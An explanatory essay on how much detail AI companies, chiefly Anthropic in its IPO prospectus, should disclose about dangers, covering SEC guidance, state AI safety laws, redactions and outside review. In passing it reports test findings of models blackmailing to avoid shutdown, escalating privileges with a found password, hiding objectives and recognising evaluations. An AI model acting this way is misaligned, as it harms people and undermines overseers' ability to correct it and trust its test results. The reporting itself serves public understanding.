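A warning can name a kind of harm, explain in general terms how it could happen, or give instructions for causing it. Suppose a company leases 50 robot parrots to each of 4,000 hotels for $300 a year per parrot, for total revenue of $60 million a year. The parrots greet guests and tell jokes, but pranksters have found a way to make them sing all night.

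| Level of detail | What the company could write | What an investor learns | What a prankster learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of harm | Our parrots may sing at night, and hotels may cancel their leases | What could go wrong | Almost nothing |
| General way | A guest can set off the singing by speaking to a parrot | The trouble spreads one parrot at a time | Speech works, but not which words |
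| Instructions | The exact words | Hardly anything more | How to do it |

Investors need to know in general terms how an attack would work, because the size of the loss depends on it. If a prankster has to speak to each parrot, a bad night at one hotel puts $15,000 of yearly revenue at risk, but if a prankster could set off every parrot at once through the company's network, all $60 million would be at risk. An investor told only that parrots may sing at night could not know which of these risks the company faces.

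Investors also need the likelihood and the cost. Suppose 40 hotels have a bad night each year and half of them cancel. The company loses 20 leases worth $15,000 each, or $300,000 a year, which is 0.5% of its revenue. An investor can use that figure to value the company without learning the words.

Whether a warning describes an attack in general terms or gives instructions for it depends on who is reading. Telling bored hotel guests that speech works might lead thousands of them to start guessing. The company should fix the parrots before it publishes if it can, and it can then describe the problem much more freely.

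### The SEC's answer for cybersecurity

The SEC has dealt with a similar problem since companies began to warn investors about hackers. In October 2011 its staff issued *CF Disclosure Guidance: Topic No. 2*, which acknowledged the concern that detailed disclosures could give intruders a "roadmap" into a company's network. The staff said securities law does not require such disclosures, but they expected each company to tell investors enough to understand its particular risks. If a material attack had already compromised customer data, it would probably not be enough for the company to warn that such an attack might occur.

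The commissioners themselves adopted guidance in February 2018 that kept this distinction. They expected companies to disclose material risks and incidents, including the financial, legal and reputational consequences, but not to publish technical information about their systems or potential weaknesses in enough detail to make an attack easier. A continuing investigation did not by itself justify silence about a material incident.

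In July 2023 the SEC turned parts of this approach into rules. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages material cybersecurity risks, and how its board and managers oversee them. The SEC first proposed asking for "policies and procedures" but changed this to "processes", partly to keep out operational details that attackers could use.

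Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report the nature, scope, timing and impact of a material cybersecurity incident. An instruction lets the company leave out technical information about its systems, weaknesses or planned response if publishing it would hinder its handling of the incident. The Attorney General has a separate power to delay the whole report.

The SEC's review of Regulation S-K may change Item 106, but probably not before Anthropic files its first annual report in early 2027. Neither of the 2023 rules applied to Anthropic's prospectus. The main rule for a company going public is still Item 105, read with the 2018 guidance.

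After Russian hackers used SolarWinds' software to get into government agencies and companies, the SEC accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found the company's general risk warnings adequate and, using the SEC's own reasoning against it, observed that describing a risk in the greatest possible detail could help attackers. He let the SEC pursue its claim that SolarWinds had falsely advertised strong passwords and access controls on its website, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

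An AI company can apply this approach directly to the theft of its model weights, which is an attack on its own computers. For misuse of its models, it can argue only by analogy, because the SEC's cybersecurity guidance is about harm to a company's own systems and data. The analogy is imperfect because hiding a network weakness protects shareholders as well as customers, while hiding how a model could help make a weapon mostly protects the public and benefits shareholders less.

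### How detailed Anthropic's warnings are

Anthropic's risk section is exceptionally long. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. It fills 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

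The length comes from the number of risks more than from detail about each one. Sorted by the three levels, the main warnings about dangerous AI look like this:

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Level of detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI could endanger humanity, particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise it, or let it act with great autonomy | Kind of harm, with a short list of causes |
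| Weapons | Its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons | Kind of harm |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers have already used AI to find weaknesses, write malware and avoid detection | General way |
| Blackmail and shutdown | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down | Kind of harm |
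| Loss of oversight | Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and may do more work than human reviewers can check | General way |
| Its own research | Misaligned models that write code and do safety research could introduce flaws into later models | General way |
| Testing incidents | One model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights, then collected more credentials | General way, in more detail than the rest |

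None of these warnings contains instructions. Even the account of the testing incidents, which comes closest, would not help anyone break into the system concerned.

More detail would be most dangerous in the warning about weapons. ABC News quotes Anthropic as writing that its models "have demonstrated" the relevant capabilities and that it expects future models to do so too. Investors can learn from this that the risk already exists and will probably last. The sentence rightly omits which steps of weapons work a model can help with.

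According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that misuse in biology could do greater harm than the cyberattacks that have already happened. That comparison helps investors rank the risks, and it is a very mild attention hazard because experts have discussed biological misuse of AI for years.

A draft that Reuters reviewed in September already contained the warnings about blackmail and shutdown, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also contained a less dramatic warning that investors might find more useful. Anthropic wrote that its models may know when it is evaluating them, and that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Some unexpected capabilities might be discovered only after a released model had caused a serious incident. Investors who read this know to put less trust in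 all the company's other safety test results, and the warning gives attackers almost no help.

The warnings on existential risk are weakest on likelihood. The passages that journalists quoted give no probability, although Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The company wrote in the prospectus only that "concerns have been raised", both inside Anthropic and elsewhere. Mowshowitz objects to the passive voice, and he has a point, because it matters to investors whether the concerns came from a junior researcher or the chief executive.

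Repeating Amodei's estimate would not have helped an attacker, so security cannot explain the omission. Anthropic could give other reasons. The estimate is a personal judgement with no agreed method behind it, and including it in a prospectus might make it look more scientific than it is. Amodei had also stated it publicly, so investors could already take it into account.

Disclosing how much Anthropic spends on safety research would also give attackers no obvious help, and it could help investors judge whether the company's spending matches its warnings. The September draft did not disclose the figure, according to The Straits Times, although the company had announced that month that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

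### What Anthropic had already published

AI companies release most major models with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's system cards contain much more about blackmail than the warning to investors does.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that someone would soon take it offline and that this person was having an affair. Quartz reported that the model often tried to blackmail the person. Anthropic acknowledged that it could get every version it tested to act inappropriately to preserve itself.

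TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time in another simulation, which combined the threat of shutdown with conflicting goals. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. It then changed its training, and said that models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in these tests.

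The published research on Claude's behaviour "resembling blackmail" describes extreme, invented situations, and newer models no longer show the problem in the same tests. A reader of the prospectus who knew only the quoted phrase might imagine Claude threatening customers. More detail would have reassured investors, and it could not have taught attackers anything new, since the research was already public. That reassurance is limited, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

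Anthropic had also announced in September that it had blocked several accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). The weapons warning that ABC News quotes covers what the models could do for such users, but not whether anyone had tried to use them that way. Investors would have understood the risk better if the company had added a sentence saying that some users apparently had tried, and that it had stopped those it found.

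Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argues how likely a model is to sabotage the company's work, whereas the warnings in the prospectus mostly list dangers without arguing how likely they are. The report describes how the sabotage might happen, what current models can do, and what evidence Anthropic has about their motives, including the incentives that training gives them.

Anthropic withholds some safety findings from the public. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text. It has evidently decided which details it considers too dangerous to publish, and most of what investors need is not among them.

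### Testing the argument for withholding detail

The argument for leaving a detail out of a prospectus depends on four premises:

- The detail would help someone cause harm.
- People who want to cause harm read prospectuses, or hear what is in them.
- They could not easily find the detail elsewhere.
- Investors lose little without it.

Publishing information can help defenders as well as attackers. When someone publishes a software flaw, defenders often gain more than attackers, because the maker can write a patch and users can install it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a theoretical paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should not assume the same about their own field. The balance depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether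 an effective defence exists and can spread quickly.

Anthropic can respond to a way around Claude's safeguards much as it would to a software flaw, by changing the model on its own servers for every customer at once. But the same method might work on other companies' models, including ones whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall, and defences against a biological weapon take much longer to build. A prospectus is also a poor way to reach defenders, because they need the full method privately and early, and investors cannot fix the problem.

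Some attackers take an interest in company filings, but neither of the two cases described here shows anyone learning a method of attack from one. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's database, and stole unpublished filings so that others could profit by trading on the news. In November 2023 a ransomware gang tried to put pressure on one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, by claiming to have reported it to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

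The closest thing to statistical evidence is *Trade Secrets and Cyber Security Breaches* (2018) by Ettredge, Guo and Li. They found that companies that mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports were more likely to suffer a later data breach than companies that did not. The link was stronger among companies that were younger, had fewer employees or were in less concentrated industries. If the mentions attracted the thieves, this would be an attention hazard, because a company reveals very little by saying that it has secrets.

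But thieves may have targeted those companies because their secrets were valuable, and would have done so even if the annual reports had not mentioned them. Outsiders cannot tell which of the other companies had secrets but did not mention them. The data also cover only breaches that became known, and a company that worries about its secrets may be better at noticing a theft. The finding hardly matters for Anthropic, since spy agencies already know that it has secrets worth stealing.

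A company should assume that anything dangerous in its prospectus will reach the people who could use it, even if it appears somewhere in 93 pages of text. Journalists published the most alarming passages of Anthropic's filing on the day it appeared, and an AI model can search thousands of filings for a few dollars.

Much of the general information about these risks is already public. Anthropic has described a blackmail test in a system card, so it could not sensibly argue that telling investors about the test is too dangerous. The best reply is Bostrom's attention hazard, the risk that repeating a public fact in a famous document makes it more prominent. That would be a reason not to collect the most dangerous published biology research in one chapter, but it wouldn't justify leaving out how often a model misbehaved in a test set in a fictional office.

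Investors lose almost nothing when a prospectus omits instructions for defeating a company's safeguards, but they can lose a great deal if it also omits the general way those safeguards fail. An AI company whose safeguards fail only when an expert spends weeks on them has a different future from one whose safeguards fail whenever somebody publishes a new trick. The company can tell investors which of these describes it without revealing how the attacks work.

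The argument for withholding details that could help an attacker therefore holds for instructions that nobody has published, but it usually fails for the kind of harm. A company has to decide case by case whether it justifies withholding the general method of attack. The hardest cases are those where a skilled reader would need only the idea to carry out the attack.

### When the size of a loss is dangerous to publish

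Figures for likelihood and cost are normally safe to publish, but a US dispute over chemical plants shows that figures alone can sometimes help an attacker. Under the Clean Air Act, thousands of plants had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency by June 1999 how far a worst-case accident could reach and how many people lived within that distance. The agency planned to put these scenarios online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected because a searchable national list could show terrorists where an attack would kill the most people, even though the scenarios did not explain how to attack a plant.

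That August, Congress stopped the agency from posting the scenarios and ordered studies of both the terrorism risk and the benefits of disclosure. Rules issued in 2000 let anyone read paper copies in federal reading rooms and take notes, but not photocopy them or see more than ten plants' scenarios a month. Most plants also had to hold a public meeting about their risks. People could still learn about nearby plants, but ranking every plant in the country would have taken years.

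A prospectus is public, so a company has to control the danger through what it writes. An AI company can safely tell investors that losing a major data centre would cost it about $10 billion, but it should not publish a table showing which sites would cost most to lose. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the 2023 cybersecurity rules, argued that incident reports create a similar problem, because a company that discloses the likely cost of an attack shows the attackers how much ransom to demand. In both cases the company can reduce the danger by giving a range or a total, which is usually all that investors need.

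### Security as an excuse for vagueness

Critics of such exceptions can fairly object that managers with something embarrassing to hide will claim that publishing it would help criminals. This excuse is especially plausible when AI companies use it, because some of what they know really is dangerous.

The SEC has penalised companies for describing security problems too vaguely. In October 2024 it fined four technology companies a total of about $7 million for playing down how the SolarWinds hackers had affected them. One of them, the email security company Mimecast, had disclosed that the hackers took some of its code, but not what kind of code or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought the SEC was second-guessing companies and demanding details that investors did not need.

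The objection is right that companies have an incentive to cite security when they want to hide bad news. But security justifies withholding only the method of an attack, not its effect on the business. A company's security reason is believable if it discloses the effect and leaves out only the method, but if it leaves out both, investors should suspect that it is protecting itself.

Investors can also compare a company's prospectus with what it tells researchers. Anthropic disclosed more about blackmail in a system card than in its warning to investors, so it did not keep the warning short because the details were dangerous. Caution about lawsuits, or a wish to look like a normal company, would explain it better. This comparison works only for findings the company has published. If it has told nobody, outsiders cannot tell whether a detail is dangerous or merely embarrassing unless an independent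 reviewer can read it.

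## Showing secrets to regulators and auditors instead of the public

A company can show a secret in full to an official or an outside expert while the public sees a summary or a redacted copy. The reviewer can then check whether the company is hiding something dangerous or merely embarrassing. SEC staff have long reviewed some company documents this way, and newer AI safety rules use similar methods. But each reviewer has a different job, and none has to assess the dangers of AI on behalf of shareholders.

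### What SEC staff can read in private

While reviewing a registration statement, SEC staff can ask for documents that the public will not see. Rule 418, set out in eCFR's *Supplemental information*, lists examples. A company going public should be ready to hand over any engineering or management report from the past 12 months on broad aspects of its business or products. If it has recently launched an important new product, the staff can also ask for the internal studies behind the launch, but not technical documents.

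An AI company's internal assessment of what its models might do wrong would probably count as a report on its products. The staff could therefore compare what managers read about a danger with what investors read about it in the prospectus.

These papers do not normally become part of the registration statement, so buyers cannot sue under section 11 over a mistake in them. The SEC also cannot release papers it has returned. Its staff must return them if the company asked for this when it handed them over and did not file them electronically, and if returning them is consistent with investor protection and the Freedom of Information Act.

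For papers that stay in the SEC's files, the company relies on exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The *Argus Leader* decision widened what counts as confidential. To claim an exemption under Rule 83, the company marks every page and sends a written request with the documents, according to eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act*. The SEC rules on the request only if somebody asks for the record.

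If somebody asks the SEC for the information, the company normally has ten calendar days to justify keeping it secret. It has to explain what harm disclosure would do, how it has protected the information, and how easily a competitor could get it elsewhere. If the SEC is not persuaded, the company can appeal to the SEC's general counsel and then go to court. A lawsuit normally delays the release until the case ends. A company's request for confidentiality lasts ten years and can be renewed. A company that never made one is presumed to have given up its objection to disclosure.

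Rule 83 also covers a company's replies to the staff's questions. The company can post a redacted reply on EDGAR and send the staff the complete one. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Requesting Confidential Treatment In Connection With SEC Comment Letters And Issuer Responses* explains that the SEC does not grant confidential treatment to the text of its own comments. Investors can therefore see what the staff asked even when part of the reply is redacted.

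### When the SEC can release Anthropic's letters

The SEC began publishing its comment letters in 2005, at least 45 days after each review ended. It later announced that it would shorten the wait to 20 business days from January 2012 (SEC, 2011). For a share offering, the wait starts when the registration statement becomes effective (SEC, *Filing Review Process*, 2019).

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on Wednesday 18 November 2026. The earliest date for the letters is Thursday 17 December, the twentieth business day after that, excluding Thanksgiving, but the staff can take longer.

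The SEC's comment letters will reveal very little about the contract terms that Anthropic redacted. Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information*, explain that SEC staff keep their correspondence about a redacted exhibit separate from the rest of the review. The staff never publish their comments on the exhibit or the company's replies.

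SEC staff publish only the letter that asks for the unredacted contract and the letter that closes the review. According to National Law Review, these letters show only that a review took place. Investors who find them among Anthropic's correspondence will know that someone at the SEC looked into the redactions, but not which passages the staff questioned. If the letters are missing, the staff probably accepted the redactions without reading the redacted text.

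### Safety laws that let companies redact their own reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of that risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

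The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A useful explanation might be that the developer cut two paragraphs on how it detects attempts to copy its model weights, because a thief could use them to avoid detection. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

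SB 53 is stricter than the SEC's redaction rule, Item 601, in one way and looser in another. Item 601 lets a company hide an immaterial contract term that is merely embarrassing, while SB 53 requires a redaction to be necessary to protect one of the listed interests. But under SB 53 a company could remove even the most alarming sentence in a safety report if publishing it would endanger the public, whereas Item 601 never lets a company remove a material term.

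SB 53 does not require the developer to send the unredacted version of these documents to anyone, though California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, could presumably demand it in an investigation. Developers must give the state some other information, which is exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

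New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same redaction clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The state began registering developers in November and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

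Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the company's safety or security measures if published.

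| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain a redaction | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | None in the public summary |
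| How long the company keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after the model goes on the market, for the supporting documents |
| Legal status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models from August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

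The American laws are less secure politically. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. States have gone ahead anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026). SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end the duty to publish without California repealing anything.

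Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the auditor must be able to see the unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

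The public will see a redacted audit report with an explanation of the redactions. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. State officials may therefore have to go to court to see material that the auditor will be able to read.

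### A redacted risk report that an outsider read in full

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on harmful aims of its own and contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. It redacted some passages from the public version but let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the full text.

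In its own published review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but criticised parts of the argument. According to Anthropic, the reviewers also endorsed its redactions. Readers who saw only the public version therefore had some assurance that the hidden passages did not contradict the conclusion.

METR could confirm that the conclusion was reasonable given the evidence it saw, but reading a report in full does not establish that the report is complete. If a company leaves out a failed test, there is no redaction for the reviewer to question. A reviewer can reduce this problem by running its own tests or interviewing staff, but it needs the company's cooperation for both. Anthropic also volunteered for this review, and a company that expects a bad result can choose not to arrange one.

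The report would have been useful to an investor, but its scope was narrow. The risk that a model sabotages its developer's work could be very low even if the risk that criminals misuse or steal the model is high.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments from September called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

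The word "auditor" might give investors more confidence than these arrangements justify. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply published standards and a federal board inspects their work. They are also liable under section 11 for the accounts they certify in a registration statement. A safety auditor has no such liability if its report stays private.

That could change if a company used the audit to sell shares. Under the SEC's Rule 436, a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report in its prospectus, and attributes it to the expert, must file the expert's written consent. Section 11 then makes the expert liable for that part of the prospectus, unless the expert can show it investigated with reasonable care. Many safety auditors would probably refuse, since one serious accident could bring claims far larger than their fees. An auditor that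 agreed would give investors a much better reason to trust its findings.

SpaceX and Anthropic completed their IPOs before this deadline. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027, so it may be the first to have such an auditor when it sells shares. Suppose the auditor warns OpenAI in March that thieves could copy its model weights, and OpenAI plans to sell shares in May. OpenAI could keep the auditor's report private, but if the weakness was material, it would still have to describe it to investors in general terms. Directors and underwriters who had read the report could hardly argue later that they had investigated carefully and found nothing wrong.

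This gives investors some protection even if they never see an audit. It also gives companies a reason to keep the auditor's work narrow, or to ask for bad findings by phone instead of in writing. Investors should therefore want to know what the auditor examined, as well as whether the company has an auditor.

### Whether private review protects investors

The arrangements differ in who reads the full text and in how much of the result reaches the public:

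| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | Who judges the redaction | What investors learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC review of a redacted contract | SEC staff, if they ask | The company, then the staff | Where text is missing, and later whether the staff reviewed it |
| Safety reports in California and New York | Nobody outside the company automatically | The company, unless the state challenges it | The redacted report and the reasons for the redactions |
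| Illinois audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the company | The company, unless the state challenges it | A redacted audit report and the reasons for the redactions |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | The company | A summary, if the code calls for one |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report | METR | Anthropic, with comments from METR | The redacted report and METR's opinion of it |
| Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | An auditor hired by each company | Presumably the company | Whatever the company or auditor publishes, and any material problem the company must disclose |

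SEC staff are the only reviewers here whose job is to protect investors, and they are not experts in AI safety. The SEC assigns filings to offices organized by industry, whose staff specialize in the industry, accounting and disclosure. The staff can notice inconsistencies between documents, but they have no mandate to judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons was sound.

Safety reviewers have the opposite limitation. SB 53 covers the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares. If a flaw in Claude drove away a third of Anthropic's customers without hurting anyone, the company could lose more than $5 billion of revenue a quarter at its recent rate, and SB 53 would not count that as a catastrophe. Damage to other people's property would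 be covered once it passed $1 billion, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the IPO price.

Information reported under California's SB 53 can reach the SEC, but nobody has to make sure that it does, and it isn't routinely used to check a prospectus. California officials may send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to a federal authority.

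The SEC could create such a check without becoming an AI safety regulator. When a frontier AI company files to sell shares, the staff could use Rule 418 to request its unredacted risk reports and any recent safety audit, and compare them with the prospectus. If an audit found that attackers got past a model's safeguards every week, but the prospectus warned that this might happen occasionally, the staff could see that investors were getting the wrong impression without having to understand the attacks.

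One serious objection is that the SEC would become a tempting target for spies. Hackers stole unpublished filings from its database in 2016. The staff could reduce the danger by reading paper copies and returning them, as they already can with unredacted contracts, or by asking for versions without technical instructions. Another objection is that investors might mistake the staff's silence for approval, but investors would still have the same right to sue, and every prospectus already warns that the SEC has not approved it.

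Private review works best alongside disclosure to investors. A regulator who knows that a company's safeguards are failing may protect the public by ordering repairs, but someone who buys shares in the meantime still pays too much.

SB 53 might also add a penalty for a misleading prospectus. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in safety reports or elsewhere, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could argue that federal securities law bars a state from regulating an offering document. Even if California won, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, far less than Anthropic's potential damages under section 11.

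### How publishing a fact weakens a later claim of secrecy

A company that publishes a fact to comply with a safety law cannot later treat it as secret in its dealings with investors. As with any other publication, the company loses trade-secret protection for the fact, the right to redact it from a contract, and protection under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. Corporate Counsel Business Journal lists public filings with other regulators among the common mistakes that make companies lose confidential treatment.

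Suppose an AI company must file as an exhibit its contract with an outside firm paid to test a model, and it redacts the clause that sets the testing at 300 hours. If it then mentions the 300 hours in a safety report, to show how much outsiders were involved, the clause is no longer private. Breheny and colleagues warn that even an accidental disclosure can oblige a company to refile the exhibit with the published information restored.

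A company loses trade secret protection only for what it has revealed. A safety report that mentions filtering dangerous biology out of the training data does not disclose how the filter works. The company can also normally still claim that the contents of a confidential report to California are secret, because the report has not been published.

Publication can also help the company in court, because the company can argue that a fact on its website was part of the total mix of information. That defence is stronger for a widely reported finding than for one on page 140 of a technical report, and it does not work for a passage the company redacted.

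If a company tells California that it removed a passage because publishing it would endanger the public, a shareholder's lawyer will ask why the prospectus did not mention the danger. The company may have a good answer if the passage described only a method of attack. But to prove that, it would probably have to show the judge the removed passage, which SB 53 requires it to keep for five years.

A company planning to sell shares has a reason to redact heavily the first time it publishes a safety report, because it can restore text later but cannot make a published fact secret again. California's requirement that redactions be necessary is supposed to prevent this, but the company judges what is necessary, and no outsider routinely reads the full text to check. The Illinois auditors could do so from 2028, if they compare the full reports with the published versions.
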